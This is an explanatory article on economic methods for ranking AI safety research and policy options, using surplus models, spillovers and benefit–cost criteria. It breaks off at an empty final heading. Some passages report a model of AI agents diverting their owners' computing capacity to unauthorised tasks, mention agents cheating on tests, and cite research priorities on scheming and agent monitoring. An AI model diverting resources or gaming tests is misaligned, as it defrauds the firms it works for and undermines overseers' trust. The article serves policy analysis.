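# How to rank AI safety research and interventions before they are tried when their effects spill across markets

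## What is being ranked, and how effects spill across markets

Funders and governments that want to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) can choose among research programmes, safety rules, taxes and subsidies. An ex ante ranking orders these options by expected net benefit before anyone has tried them. Economists have produced such rankings for decades, mostly for agricultural research, by estimating how each option would change what people produce, buy and pay. Ranking is difficult because an option also has effects outside the market, sector or country in which it operates. Economists call these effects spillovers, and counting them can change the order.

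A hypothetical funder can afford only one of two projects. The first would develop a better way for outside auditors to find dangerous faults in an AI system before its release. The second would develop a technique that makes AI services safer and cheaper to run. If the funder counts only the effects on buyers and sellers of AI services, the technique probably ranks higher, because lower prices help customers immediately, while an audit adds a cost.

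Counting the effects on other people could change this ranking. Suppose the technique cuts the harm to bystanders from each task by 10 per cent, but also lowers the price, so customers run 20 per cent more tasks. Total harm to bystanders then rises by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Regulators abroad might copy the audit method at almost no cost, and most of its benefit would then go to people who never bought anything in the funder's own market. Under other assumptions, the technique would still rank above the audit method. To rank the two, the funder has to decide whose gains and losses count and work out how they arise.

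### The basic terms

Ranking ex ante means comparing options by their estimated effects before trying them, as a household does when it chooses between a new boiler and loft insulation using estimates of next winter's bills. Comparing the actual bills in spring would be an ex post evaluation. *Science under Scarcity* (Alston, Norton and Pardey, 1995), a manual on setting priorities for agricultural research, covers both and recommends formal methods mainly for choices between broad programmes. For single projects, the cost of refining the choice may exceed the gain, nobody can cleanly separate one project's contribution from those of related projects, and close management can stifle creative work. It therefore usually makes sense to rank programmes, such as research on auditing, rather than individual teams' grant proposals.

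The usual measure of benefit is economic surplus. If a customer would pay up to $4 for a coffee that sells for $3, and the café spends $2 to make it, the customer and the café each gain $1, so the cup yields $2 of surplus. Adding up all the cups gives the surplus of the coffee market. Alston and colleagues justify this sum with three postulates that the economist Arnold Harberger set out in 1971: the most a buyer will pay for a unit measures its value to that buyer, the least a seller will accept measures its cost to that seller, and a dollar counts equally whoever receives it. The third is a value judgement that a funder who cares most about poor people may reject.

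Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price. If bus fares rise by 10 per cent and passengers make 4 per cent fewer trips, the elasticity of demand is −0.4. Elasticity affects who gains and how much. Alston and colleagues show that when research lowers farmers' costs but shoppers buy hardly any more food at the lower price, farm revenue falls, and farmers as a group can end up worse off even though total surplus grows.

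External harm is harm to people who are not party to a transaction. The price of firewood covers cutting and delivery, but not the smoke that drifts into the house next door. Expert opinion suggests a similar gap in AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility for addressing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users at least choose the service and may pay for it, while much of the public does neither.

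A market is in equilibrium when buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer at the going price. A partial-equilibrium, or single-market, model follows how one market adjusts and holds the rest of the economy fixed. For example, a baker might work out how a more efficient oven will change the price of bread, assuming that flour prices, wages and rent stay the same. But when a car factory opens in a small town, wages and rents rise, cafés lose staff to the factory and gain customers from it, and families with more income spend more on everything. A general-equilibrium model solves for all these changes together, including the change in incomes. Multi-market models fall between the two, with several linked goods or countries adjusting but not the whole economy. The boundaries are blurred in practice. Alston and colleagues point out that most analyses hold something fixed, and that the important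 thing is to be clear about what.

### Four routes of spillover

Effects spill across markets through prices, relocation, knowledge that others reuse, and shared risk. A single option can have effects through all four channels, some in opposite directions, so it helps to consider each channel separately.

Prices link people who never deal with each other. If a safety rule makes automated customer service more expensive, some firms will hire staff instead, which raises call-centre wages. Those firms will also rent less computing capacity, which lowers its price for everyone else. These effects also cross borders. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) treats AI as an input that a country imports at a price. In its general-equilibrium model, cheap AI may lower displaced workers' real wages, and those wages may fall further if suppliers with market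 power then raise the price. The paper is about competition and wages, but a safety rule that changed the price of exported AI services would affect foreign workers in the same way.

Relocation moves the activity itself. If a town charges for rubbish collection, some of the rubbish may turn up in the next town. Similarly, if a country taxes AI computing, developers may build their data centres elsewhere, and the risks go with them. Leakage is the share of a local reduction in harm that is offset by more harm elsewhere. It is negative when harm falls in both places. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) cites research on natural resources in which an emissions tax on one sector also reduces emissions elsewhere by shifting resources around the economy. It would therefore be a mistake to reduce the estimated benefit of every local policy by a standard percentage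 on the assumption that activity always moves elsewhere.

Knowledge can spread across markets without anyone buying anything or moving. Once someone publishes a good audit method, a regulator on another continent can use it without leaving less of it for others, and the funder who paid for it collects nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this leads to too little safety research. Such research consists mostly of intangible assets such as algorithms, for which economists find spillovers more often than for other assets, and much of its cost comes at the start. The argument is an inference from what safety research has in common with other research, and nobody has measured the shortfall. Reuse can also be harmful, because a method developed for safety may help to build more powerful systems. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*,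 finds that this possibility has more effect on how much is lost by committing early to a fixed funding rule than other uncertainty about how safety research works.

Shared risk is the most direct route by which effects spill across markets. Every house behind a levee depends on the levee's weakest stretch, whether or not the owners trade with one another. In Pinter's model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert part of it from their owner's work to an unauthorised task. More diversion across the economy raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everybody's output. Each investor treats that probability as given, because one firm's capacity barely affects it, so no investor accounts for the danger they all create together. Pinter assumes the link between diversion and loss rather than estimating it. One firm's AI agents have already harmed another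 firm on a smaller scale, and Pinter cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### When a price change is more than a transfer

Of the four routes, prices reach the most markets, too many for an analyst to follow every price change. But many of these changes hardly affect total welfare. Kotchen and Levinson (2022), in *When Can Benefit–Cost Analyses Ignore Secondary Markets?*, explain why with the example of coffee and tea. Suppose a policy raises the price of coffee and some people switch to tea. The loss measured in the coffee market already accounts for this switching, because the demand curve for coffee reflects how easily people can switch. The larger demand for tea is therefore not a separate gain for tea drinkers, whose tea is no better than before. If growers can supply more tea at the same cost, the price of tea doesn't change and there is nothing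 else to count.

Usually, though, extra tea costs more to grow. In an illustrative example, people buy 100 cups at $1.00, and after switching from coffee they want 120 at that price. The price rises to $1.10, where growers sell 110. If supply and demand are straight lines, growers gain $10.50 and tea drinkers lose $11.50. Nearly all of the tea drinkers' loss is a transfer to growers, but the remaining $1 is a loss to society as a whole. Kotchen and Levinson show that, leaving aside the effect of price changes on people's real incomes, this remainder is always a loss, whether the price in the original market rises or falls and whether people use the goods together or in place of each other.

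They then estimate its size for a tax on sugary drinks in Mexico, with milk as the substitute, and a tax on heating oil in the United States, with natural gas as the substitute. In both cases, leaving out the linked market causes a smaller error than the likely uncertainty about the elasticity of demand in the taxed market. This is somewhat reassuring, because official analyses mostly leave linked markets out. Kotchen and Levinson reviewed the analyses of 56 major rules under the US Clean Air Act and found that, with rare exceptions, the analyses ignored these markets.

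All of this assumes that the linked markets have no market power or external harm, as Kotchen and Levinson do from the start. If each cup of tea in the example also causes 30 cents of damage to a river, the ten extra cups add $3 of harm, and the net loss rises from $1 to $4. The $10.50 is still only a transfer. The change in harm equals the harm per unit times the change in quantity. It can be positive or negative, because a price change that shrank the tea market would reduce the damage to the river.

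For the funder's cheaper AI technique, the analyst should therefore focus on linked markets with substantial external harm. If the technique draws customers from a rival service that endangers nobody outside the sale, the analyst can usually ignore the rival's lost revenue when estimating total welfare. If it draws them from a service that puts the public at risk, the ranking should credit the technique with the reduction in risk. Even modest external effects can distort an estimate. *Should Benefit–Cost Analyses Take Account of General Equilibrium Effects?* (2007) finds that, in an economy with existing distortions and pollution, errors in approximating the welfare effects of new taxes can increase threefold, even when environmental amenities account for under 3 per cent of broadly defined income.

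### Where the methods come from

The practice of putting a money value on research began in agriculture. In the late 1940s, economists at the US Department of Agriculture and the University of Chicago noticed that land, labour and machinery explained only part of the growth in American farm output, and they attributed some of the rest to research. Theodore Schultz in 1953 and Zvi Griliches in 1958 estimated the benefits of that research. By the early 1970s, later economists were applying the same methods to future budgets rather than past spending. *Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (2020), a report on a network of international agricultural research centres, still takes many of its methods from Alston and colleagues.

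Environmental and trade economists supplied other parts. US executive orders have required benefit–cost analyses since 1981, which gave economists a steady reason to put a monetary value on pollution and other harms that prices leave out. Trade economists built models in which prices in many countries move together. Such models of world agriculture existed by 1995, but Alston and colleagues had seen them used very little to set research priorities.

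Methods for evaluating agricultural research are weakest at accounting for external harm, which is where AI safety would rely on them most. Alston and colleagues wrote that the literature had neglected how to measure the benefits of research when external harm is present. More than a decade later, the IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science, still found few formal ex ante models that included environmental consequences among their explicit criteria. These methods were built to value gains such as cheaper wheat, and they would need considerable additions to value a reduction in the chance of disaster.

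AI safety also lacks a track record. An agricultural economist estimating what a new breeding programme might achieve can consult crop trials, decades of prices and many studies of earlier programmes' returns. No comparable evidence shows how much harm a million dollars of past AI safety research prevented. Climate policy, like AI safety, deals with large future harms, but Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, warned that AI development might be faster, less quantifiable and less predictable than climate change, with more scientific disagreement. For now, most of the numbers in a ranking of AI safety options must come from expert judgement. Saeri and colleagues chose to poll experts partly because empirical data on many of the risks is limited.

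### Existing rankings of AI safety options

No published study appears to rank a list of AI safety options under both partial and general equilibrium. The closest work is Pinter's two-sector model and a 2018 study of potato research. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises overall human welfare, while a charge in the other sector lowers it. Economists have identified the wider problem but have not solved it. In 2023, Siegmann listed efficient ways of guiding technology towards higher welfare among the open questions. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers entering the field, suggests comparing risks by how many people they affect, how badly they affect them, how many others already work on them and how tractable they are.

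Several studies produce some kind of ranking. Saeri and colleagues rank 24 risks, with dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics at the top. But a ranking of risks cannot substitute for a ranking of options, because a severe risk may have no good remedy and a milder one may have a cheap remedy. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, come closer to ranking options. Their 53 experts rated areas of technical research, from a list of 105, for importance and tractability on five-point scales. Importance meant whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a score out of 25.

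Research on how new abilities emerge as AI models grow has the highest score, 21.25, based on three ratings for importance and four for tractability. A cautious funder might reasonably prefer oversight and monitoring of AI agents, which scored 19.70 with nine ratings on each scale. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional. Their list deliberately leaves out governance, so it can't be used to compare a research programme with a rule or a tax. Neither scale measures whether the research would make AI services cheaper and so more widely used.

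*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) compares policies before adoption. Members of the author panel scored each measure's cost from 1 (manageable within existing budgets) to 3 (substantial new funding or major operational change), and any member could rule a measure out by scoring it 4. These costs stay the same in every simulated scenario, so a score of 3 doesn't reflect who pays or how the cost would change if prices moved or firms left.

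Gan offers an explicit economic model of a narrower choice. A regulator wants one AI laboratory to devote more computing capacity to safety research and can take it either from paying customers or from research on more powerful systems. The better source is the one that removes more danger for each unit of service customers lose. In the central case, it is better to take capacity from customers if they will receive more than 63.5 per cent of the laboratory's capacity after the race to build stronger systems ends, and from capability research if they will receive less. With a larger allowance for lost services, the threshold rises above 100 per cent, so capability research is always the better source. The ranking reverses even though the model includes only two options, one laboratory and no other markets.

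## Describing every option in the same terms

Safety options fail in different ways. A research project may produce nothing usable, firms may ignore a rule, and a subsidy may go to companies that would have acted without it. To compare them, an analyst needs the same estimates for each option, set out on one input sheet.

### The input sheet

The sheet begins with the comparison case, which is what would happen over the same years without the option. It then lists the cost of the research or policy and the probability that it works as intended. The research lag is the time before there is anything to use, and the adoption lag is the further time before people use it widely. The adoption ceiling is the largest share of use the option will ever reach.

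Two more entries describe how the option changes users' costs and the external harm per unit of use wherever someone adopts it. These must stay separate because they can change total harm in opposite directions. The last entry records who bears each effect and in which country, since a national government and a global charity may count different people.

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) nearly fills in this sheet for a real option. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from suppliers, and someone could order hazardous genetic material the same way. AI tools add to the danger by making genetic sequences easier to design. Suppliers can screen orders by checking the sequence and the customer, but no law requires this across the European Union (EU). The table compares a mandatory screening rule with a hypothetical research project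 on a tool that monitors AI agents.

| Entry | Monitoring tool for AI agents (illustrative figures) | Mandatory EU screening of DNA orders (RAND Europe) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison case | Agents cause $1 billion of external harm every year | Current practice, in which some suppliers screen voluntarily |
| Cost | $10 million of research | Compliance, including €100 to check the customer behind each flagged order |
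| Probability of success | 80 per cent | No research stage; success depends on compliance and on how well screening works |
| Lags | One year of research; adoption reaches half its ceiling in year 3 | Annual averages over ten years |
| Adoption ceiling | 60 per cent of agent use | Nearly all orders within the EU |
| Users' costs | 1 per cent higher | Higher, through delayed, altered or abandoned research |
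| Harm per unit of use | 10 per cent lower | Lower risk of accidents and deliberate misuse |
| Where effects fall | Costs on firms that run agents; less harm to outsiders wherever firms use the tool | Costs on EU suppliers and laboratories; modelled for action by the EU alone |

RAND Europe estimates that the rule would bring average net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year, with €6 of avoided losses for every €1 spent. These figures imply costs of roughly €0.9 billion a year. The true costs may be lower, since some companies report spending about $20 on a customer check, compared with the €100 assumed in the model. The benefits are less certain because they come from preventing rare disasters and depend on assumptions about how well screening works and how fully people comply.

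The analysis also covers two weaker policies. Voluntary guidance brings net benefits of €193 million a year, and making screening a condition of EU research grants and procurement brings about €1.1 billion. All three estimates are relative to current practice. If the EU would otherwise adopt the grant condition, the mandatory rule adds about €3.5 billion a year rather than €4.6 billion.

Leaving out the comparison case can badly distort an estimate. Suppose suppliers already screen 60 per cent of orders and a rule would raise the share to 95 per cent. The rule adds 35 percentage points, so an analyst who credits it with all 95 overstates its effect by a factor of almost three. The omission can also make a useful option look harmful. If harm would otherwise grow from $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and an option holds it to $1.2 billion, a before-and-after comparison shows harm rising by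 $200 million, although the option prevents $300 million.

The entry for location is the least complete part of the screening analysis. RAND Europe counts research that leaves the EU as a cost and accounts for some attackers ordering from suppliers elsewhere, but it discusses the wider movement of activity abroad without modelling it. It suggests that broader international uptake would raise net benefits by about 50 per cent, so a funder who counts people outside the EU could reach a quite different total.

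### Why speed matters

Users rarely adopt a new tool all at once. A few try it first, more follow when they hear that it works, and growth slows once only the reluctant remain. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

adoption in year t = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here C is the ceiling, m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the speed. With k = 1, adoption takes about 4.4 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling.

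Suppose the monitoring tool competes for money with a new method of training safer agents. The training method, also invented, takes five years to develop and has a 40 per cent chance of success. It cuts harm per unit of use by 30 per cent and reaches half its ceiling in year 8. The two options have the same cost, the same 60 per cent ceiling and the same speed of adoption (k = 1), and each comes into use the year after its research ends. At full adoption, the monitoring tool prevents an expected $48 million of harm a year ($1 billion × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8), and the training method prevents $72 million. Adding up the years gives these totals:

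| Expected harm prevented (illustrative) | Monitoring tool | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | $351 million | $180 million |
| Over 20 years | $831 million | $895 million |
| Over 20 years, discounted at 5 per cent a year | $482 million | $456 million |

After ten years, the monitoring tool has produced far more benefit than the training method because firms have been using it for most of that time. After 20 years, the training method has produced more. Discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits, puts the monitoring tool ahead again. A funder therefore has to choose the period and the discount rate before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose the ones that favour its preferred project.

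The example assumes that annual harm stays constant in the comparison case and that neither option becomes obsolete. If AI agents spread and harm grows, later benefits count for more, which favors the training method. But AI systems change quickly, and a five-year project may produce a method for a kind of agent that nobody uses any more. A full sheet should therefore also include an estimate of how long each option will remain useful.

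### Scoring options instead

A quicker approach is to score each option for importance, tractability and neglectedness. In their exact form, these three quantities multiply to give the benefit of an extra dollar:

- Importance is the value of solving 1 per cent of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1 per cent increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the resources.

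Suppose solving 1 per cent of a problem is worth $10 million, and a 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.1 per cent of it. If the world spends $20 million on the problem, a $1 million grant is a 5 per cent increase, so it solves 0.5 per cent of the problem and is worth $5 million. If the world spends $200 million, the same grant is worth $0.5 million.

In practice, people usually rate options on a short scale without units. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy measured importance by how strongly experts agreed that the reduction in risk would be significant. A respondent who strongly agrees is confident that the reduction would be significant, but may not think it would be especially large. An area that scores 20 does not necessarily prevent twice as much harm as one that scores 10. The survey also has no separate rating for neglectedness,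 although the tractability rating, which concerns extra money, partly covers it.

The sample was small for a list of 105 areas. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and February 2025, and 53 took part. They gave 546 assessments, about five per area, and 29 areas received too few ratings to rank. Many of those invited had written important publications in the areas, and the survey encouraged people to rate only areas they knew. This meant that knowledgeable people rated each area, but it also let them rate their own fields. Because the responses were anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

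The five highest-ranked areas were:

- how new abilities emerge as models grow (21.25);
- tests of whether AI could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22);
- tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested (20.19);
- oversight and monitoring of AI agents (19.70);
- tests of hacking ability (19.13).

The order at the top is fragile. If one of the three people who rated the importance of emergence research had chosen 4 instead of 5, it would have scored 19.83 and ranked third instead of first. The sixth area, finding hidden or previously unmeasured abilities in AI models, scored 18.59 with 16 ratings on each scale, so a funder could reasonably trust that result more than most of the five above it.

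Grant size also affects the ranking. Respondents judged what $10 million could achieve in two years, which counts against work that needs more money or time. For example, access control and interface hardening, which protects the points where people and programs connect to an AI system, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Irregular, an AI security company, worked with RAND and others on a paper informed by more than 20 experts, and its *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes a similar split. The most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and ways of responding to incidents, while the most important tended to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. A charity with $10 million should therefore not expect its ranking to match that of a government with $1 billion.

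*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) presents research problems that participants in an international scientific meeting in May 2026 consider top priorities. Such a document can help a funder decide which options to list, but the funder would still need individual estimates of costs, lags and effects to fill in the sheets.

Scores are least useful for spillovers. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues worried that research on emergence, the top-ranked area, could help developers build more capable systems, offsetting its safety benefits. The score doesn't account for this risk or distinguish areas that benefit one country from areas that benefit everyone. A separate rating for spillovers wouldn't solve the problem, because their size and even their direction depend on quantities such as how much an option lowers the price of a service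 and how much more people then use it.

### Asking experts for quantities

Structured elicitation means asking experts for those quantities directly. Mutangadura and Norton (1999) used it in *Agricultural research priority setting under multiple objectives* to rank programmes for Zimbabwe's public agricultural research service. Over three rounds, they interviewed 90 people about how research would likely change yields and costs, how likely it was to succeed, how long it would take, and how quickly farmers would adopt the results and later abandon them. The first round covered 66 scientists and extension officers, who advise farmers. In later rounds, administrators, farmers' representatives and others with broad knowledge helped revise answers that looked too optimistic or too pessimistic.

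Extension officers concentrated on questions about adoption, and economists estimated how production of particular crops would expand or contract regardless of research. An AI safety funder could divide the work similarly. Researchers could estimate technical success, engineers at AI companies could estimate running costs and adoption, and people with no stake in a project could review its estimated probability of success.

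That review is important because a project's advocates often know the most about it and have the most to gain. In the earlier example, the training method has a 40 per cent chance of success. If its developers persuaded the funder that the chance was 80 per cent, its expected benefit over ten years would double to $360 million, just above the monitoring tool's $351 million, which would be enough to change the decision.

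Mutangadura and Norton also asked what would happen with no funding, current funding and 50 per cent more. The answers for no funding are the baseline, and the other two allow each addition to a budget to be ranked separately. Maize research at current funding was worth 604 million Zimbabwe dollars in discounted benefits. Increasing its funding by half added another 259 million, more than the 147 million from the whole existing cotton programme. A list ranked only by crop would put cotton second, without showing that the next dollar might do more good in maize.

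The sheets recorded benefits separately for large and small farms and for regions with high and low agricultural potential. This let Mutangadura and Norton calculate how much favouring smallholders would reduce total benefits, and the loss was relatively modest. A funder could likewise record the benefits of an AI safety option separately for each country, or for AI users and for people who only bear the risk. The interviews' main drawback is that they aimed at consensus. A single agreed figure doesn't show how far apart the experts were at the start, so a funder should keep the individual answers as well.

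### Asking language models

An analyst who cannot find enough experts might ask AI instead. Pinter did so to find plausible values for a one-sector version of his model of diversion by AI agents. He collected twelve assessments, three each from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. He asked each language model to imagine 10,000 identical British software firms whose AI coding agents together work ten million hours a year.

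Pinter asked three main questions. How much capacity would agents divert if there were no risk of a common loss? If they diverted 10 per cent, how likely would a loss of at least 5 per cent of output be? If that loss happened, what share of their income would people keep? He then solved for equilibrium diversion, the level at which the agents' choices are consistent with the risk those choices create. In one Gemini response, agents would divert 6.5 per cent without the risk, and diverting 10 per cent would bring a 2 per cent chance of a common loss. Taking the risk into account raises diversion to 6.63 per cent, and the chance of a loss at that level is 1.33 per cent (1 − 0.98^0.663).

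Those were the highest of the central results. Across the twelve assessments, equilibrium diversion ranged from 1.01 to 6.63 per cent of capacity and the probability of a common loss from 0.10 to 1.33 per cent. Low diversion was largely an assumption, as Pinter himself points out, so the results are less reassuring than they look. The language models' estimates of diversion were already between 1 and 6.5 per cent, and the economic model added at most 0.126 percentage points.

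The twelve answers are language models' estimates, and nobody observed an AI agent diverting capacity. They are also not twelve independent estimates, because most of the variation comes from the choice of language model. Estimates of diversion without the risk were about 2 per cent or less in every Claude and GPT response and 4 per cent or more in every Gemini and Grok response. Some responses counted cheating on tests within a firm as diversion, and others counted actions that affect shared systems. Pinter could not verify the exact model versions or settings, and some later responses mentioned earlier messages although each was supposed to come from a fresh conversation. As a possible next step, he suggests estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents actually divert.

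The less favourable answers were much worse. Upper estimates of the chance of a common loss at 10 per cent diversion ran from 8 to 30 per cent, and lower estimates of the share of income people would keep ran from 25 to 60 per cent. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter tested a further combination of values, which fell within the ranges of one response but which no language model had proposed, and found three possible equilibria, with diversion of zero, 8.5 and 28.1 per cent. The exercise does not estimate how likely that combination is.

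A funder who copied only the central figures onto an input sheet would miss most of the danger. In the first GPT response, the central figures imply an expected common loss of about 0.03 per cent of output (a 0.209 per cent chance of losing 15 per cent). Its worst scenario implies an expected loss of about 58 per cent (an 83 per cent chance of losing 70 per cent). If the funder gave that scenario a 1 per cent chance, it would add about 0.58 per cent of output to the expected loss, nearly 19 times the central figure. Each uncertain entry on the sheet therefore needs a range, with a probability for each extreme case.

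## Ranking options within a single market

The entries on an input sheet are in different units, such as years, percentages and dollars. An analyst can combine them by calculating how much each option would add to the economic surplus of one market, holding all other prices fixed.

### From a cost saving to a gain in surplus

A supply and demand graph has quantity on the horizontal axis and price on the vertical axis. The demand curve slopes down because buyers want more at lower prices, and the supply curve slopes up because each extra unit costs more to provide than the last. The market settles where the curves cross, at price P and quantity Q.

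Suppose a new technique cuts the cost of every unit by the same amount, k. The whole supply curve drops by k and crosses the demand curve at a lower price and a larger quantity. The gain in surplus is the area between the old and new supply curves, up to the demand curve. Most of it is a strip worth k × Q, the saving on the Q units that people were already buying. The rest is a triangle, the gain on the extra units, worth half of k times the increase in quantity.

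The supply shift, K, is this drop as a share of the original price (k/P). The price itself falls by a smaller proportion, Z, because sellers keep part of the saving. Buyers then want ηZ more, where η is the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. Sellers are better off by K − Z on each unit, so they offer ε(K − Z) more, where ε is the elasticity of supply. These two increases must be equal, which gives:

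Z = Kε / (ε + η)

gain to buyers = PQ × Z × (1 + ½Zη)

gain to sellers = PQ × (K − Z) × (1 + ½Zη)

total gain = PQ × K × (1 + ½Zη)

Alston and colleagues give the same formulas, assuming straight-line curves, a competitive market and an equal saving on every unit.

### Finding the supply shift

For farm research, Nagy and Quddus (1998), in *National agricultural commodity research priorities for Pakistan*, calculate K from estimates like those on the input sheet:

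K = (yield gain / ε − cost change / (1 + yield gain)) × probability of success × adoption

The yield gain is the extra output from the same land or, for an AI service, the extra work from the same computing capacity. This gain moves the supply curve to the right, but K measures a downward move, so the formula divides the gain by the supply elasticity, ε. If ε is 0.5, sellers need a 20 per cent higher price before they will offer 10 per cent more, so a 10 per cent move to the right equals a 20 per cent move down. The formula then subtracts any increase in spending on other inputs, spread over the larger output. Nagy and Quddus also reduce K as the research becomes outdated. On their schedule, adoption of most crop research reaches 50 per cent in year 15, but the research has lost 35 per cent of its value by then, so effective adoption is 32.5 per cent.

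Dividing by a small elasticity can produce impossible results. Pakistani scientists expected generously funded research to raise citrus yields by 80 per cent. Nagy and Quddus used a supply elasticity of 0.2, so the first term of the formula is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, a 400 per cent fall in unit cost. Citrus came second in their ranking at that level of funding. With an elasticity of 1, the bracketed part of the formula would be less than a fifth as large. AI companies can often measure the cost of a task directly, and analysts who have that figure should use it instead of converting a yield gain.

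Success also needs a clear definition before anyone estimates its probability. Alston and colleagues found that some scientists took success to mean completing their trials, which might have no economic value. A better definition of success is finding a technique that saves enough for companies to adopt it. Engineers can then estimate the smallest, most likely and largest saving if the research succeeds. If their estimates are 1, 3 and 8 per cent, the average under a triangular distribution is (1 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 4 per cent.

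### A worked example

Suppose a research project could let AI companies run safety checks with less computing power. Customers spend $100 billion a year on the companies' services, and the technique would cut the cost of providing a service by 4 per cent for companies that adopt it. The project has a 50 per cent chance of success, half the market would adopt the technique, and both elasticities are 1.

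There is no separate yield gain, so K is 4% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. The price falls by 0.5 per cent. The total gain is $100 billion × 0.01 × 1.0025, or about $1.0 billion a year, of which the triangle contributes $2.5 million. If companies use the technique in years 4 to 10, the gains are worth about $5.0 billion today at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

The $1.0 billion is an average of two outcomes. The project will either fail and bring nothing or succeed and bring about $2.0 billion a year. Calculating the gain for each outcome and then averaging the two adds only $2.5 million, because the total is almost proportional to K when K is small.

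Elasticities affect who gains much more than they affect the total. Buyers receive ε / (ε + η) of the gain, which is half in this example. With less responsive demand (an elasticity of 0.25), buyers would receive 80 per cent, but the total would still be about $1.0 billion. In a country too small to affect the world price, the price would not fall, so sellers would receive the whole gain. Nagy and Quddus estimated the value of chickpea and maize research with both a fixed and a changing price, and found little difference.

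A more important assumption is that every unit becomes cheaper by the same amount. If the saving instead rises steadily from almost nothing for the cheapest providers to the full amount for the most expensive, the supply curve pivots rather than dropping evenly. The formula in Alston and colleagues for this case gives a total gain of about $0.5 billion, half as much as with an even drop. Buyers gain as much as before, but sellers gain almost nothing. An analyst should therefore find out whether a technique helps the most efficient AI companies or mainly those with high costs.

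Who counts as a buyer or a seller also depends on which market the analyst measures. The profits of firms that build services on AI models are part of the buyers' gain in the market for access to those models, but part of the sellers' gain in the market for the finished services. Alston and colleagues show that the total gain is the same either way, but a funder who cares about households needs to know who is in each group.

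### Choosing a ranking criterion

Net present value (NPV) is discounted benefits minus discounted costs. The benefit–cost ratio is discounted benefits divided by discounted costs. The internal rate of return is the discount rate at which NPV is zero, so an option stops being worthwhile if the discount rate rises above it.

A different option can come first under each of these criteria. The table adds a cost to the worked example and compares it with two other invented projects.

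| Project (illustrative) | Cost today | Benefit | NPV at 5 per cent | Benefit–cost ratio | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper safety checks | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion a year, years 4–10 | $4.01 billion | 5.0 | 35 per cent |
| Automated code verification | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion a year, years 8–14 | $2.79 billion | 6.6 | 26 per cent |
| Shared database of faults | $0.5 billion | $0.75 billion a year, years 1–4 | $2.16 billion | 5.3 | 146 per cent |

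The project to make safety checks cheaper has the highest NPV because it is large. Code verification returns the most per dollar, and the fault database has the highest rate of return because it pays off quickly. With $1 billion to spend, a funder who chose by NPV would fund only the safety checks project and gain $4.01 billion. The same money would pay for both of the other projects, which together gain $4.95 billion.

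The benefit–cost ratio is the best guide when the budget is fixed. If large projects leave part of the budget unspent, the funder should compare the total net present value (NPV) of each affordable combination. NPV is more useful for choosing between versions of an intervention, such as a strict and a lenient safety rule, when only one can apply and money is not the limit. The internal rate of return is the least useful of the three for ranking because it ignores scale and favours quick results.

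When a funder has a fixed budget, the benefit-cost ratio should divide by the funder's own spending. Suppose a rule costs a regulator $10 million and companies $90 million, and brings $200 million of benefits. Dividing the benefits by all the costs gives a ratio of 2. Subtracting the companies' costs from the benefits and dividing by the regulator's spending gives 11. The net benefit is $100 million either way. RAND Europe estimates that DNA screening avoids €6 of losses for every €1 spent, but that spending includes suppliers' and laboratories' costs, so a funder shouldn't compare the estimate with the return on a research grant.

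A comparison by Nagy and Quddus shows how much the choice of criterion matters. It covered research on 30 crops and three kinds of livestock at three levels of funding, using a discount rate of 8 per cent. At double the existing budget, cotton research had a higher NPV than research on pulses such as chickpeas and lentils (54.7 billion rupees against 9.1 billion), but a lower net benefit per rupee spent (62 rupees against 134). Net benefit per rupee is the benefit–cost ratio minus one, so both measures give the same ranking.

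Nagy and Quddus also tested what research a budget of 5 billion rupees could pay for at the level of funding that scientists considered optimal. Choosing crops by net benefit per rupee funded research on 15 crops instead of the eight chosen by NPV, and brought 3.53 billion rupees more in total. Ranking by internal rate of return gave yet another order. Tomatoes had a slightly higher rate than wheat (100 against 97 per cent), although wheat returned 80 rupees per rupee spent and tomatoes 27.

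Average returns can still mislead a funder deciding where to add money. Moving from double funding to the optimal level would raise the discounted cost of pulse research by 176 million rupees and its NPV by 5.1 billion, or 29 rupees for each extra rupee spent. For cotton, the same move would raise the cost by 1.32 billion rupees and NPV by 47.3 billion, or 36 rupees for each extra rupee. Pulses have the higher average return at both levels of funding, but the extra money would add more value in cotton.

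### Who would invest anyway

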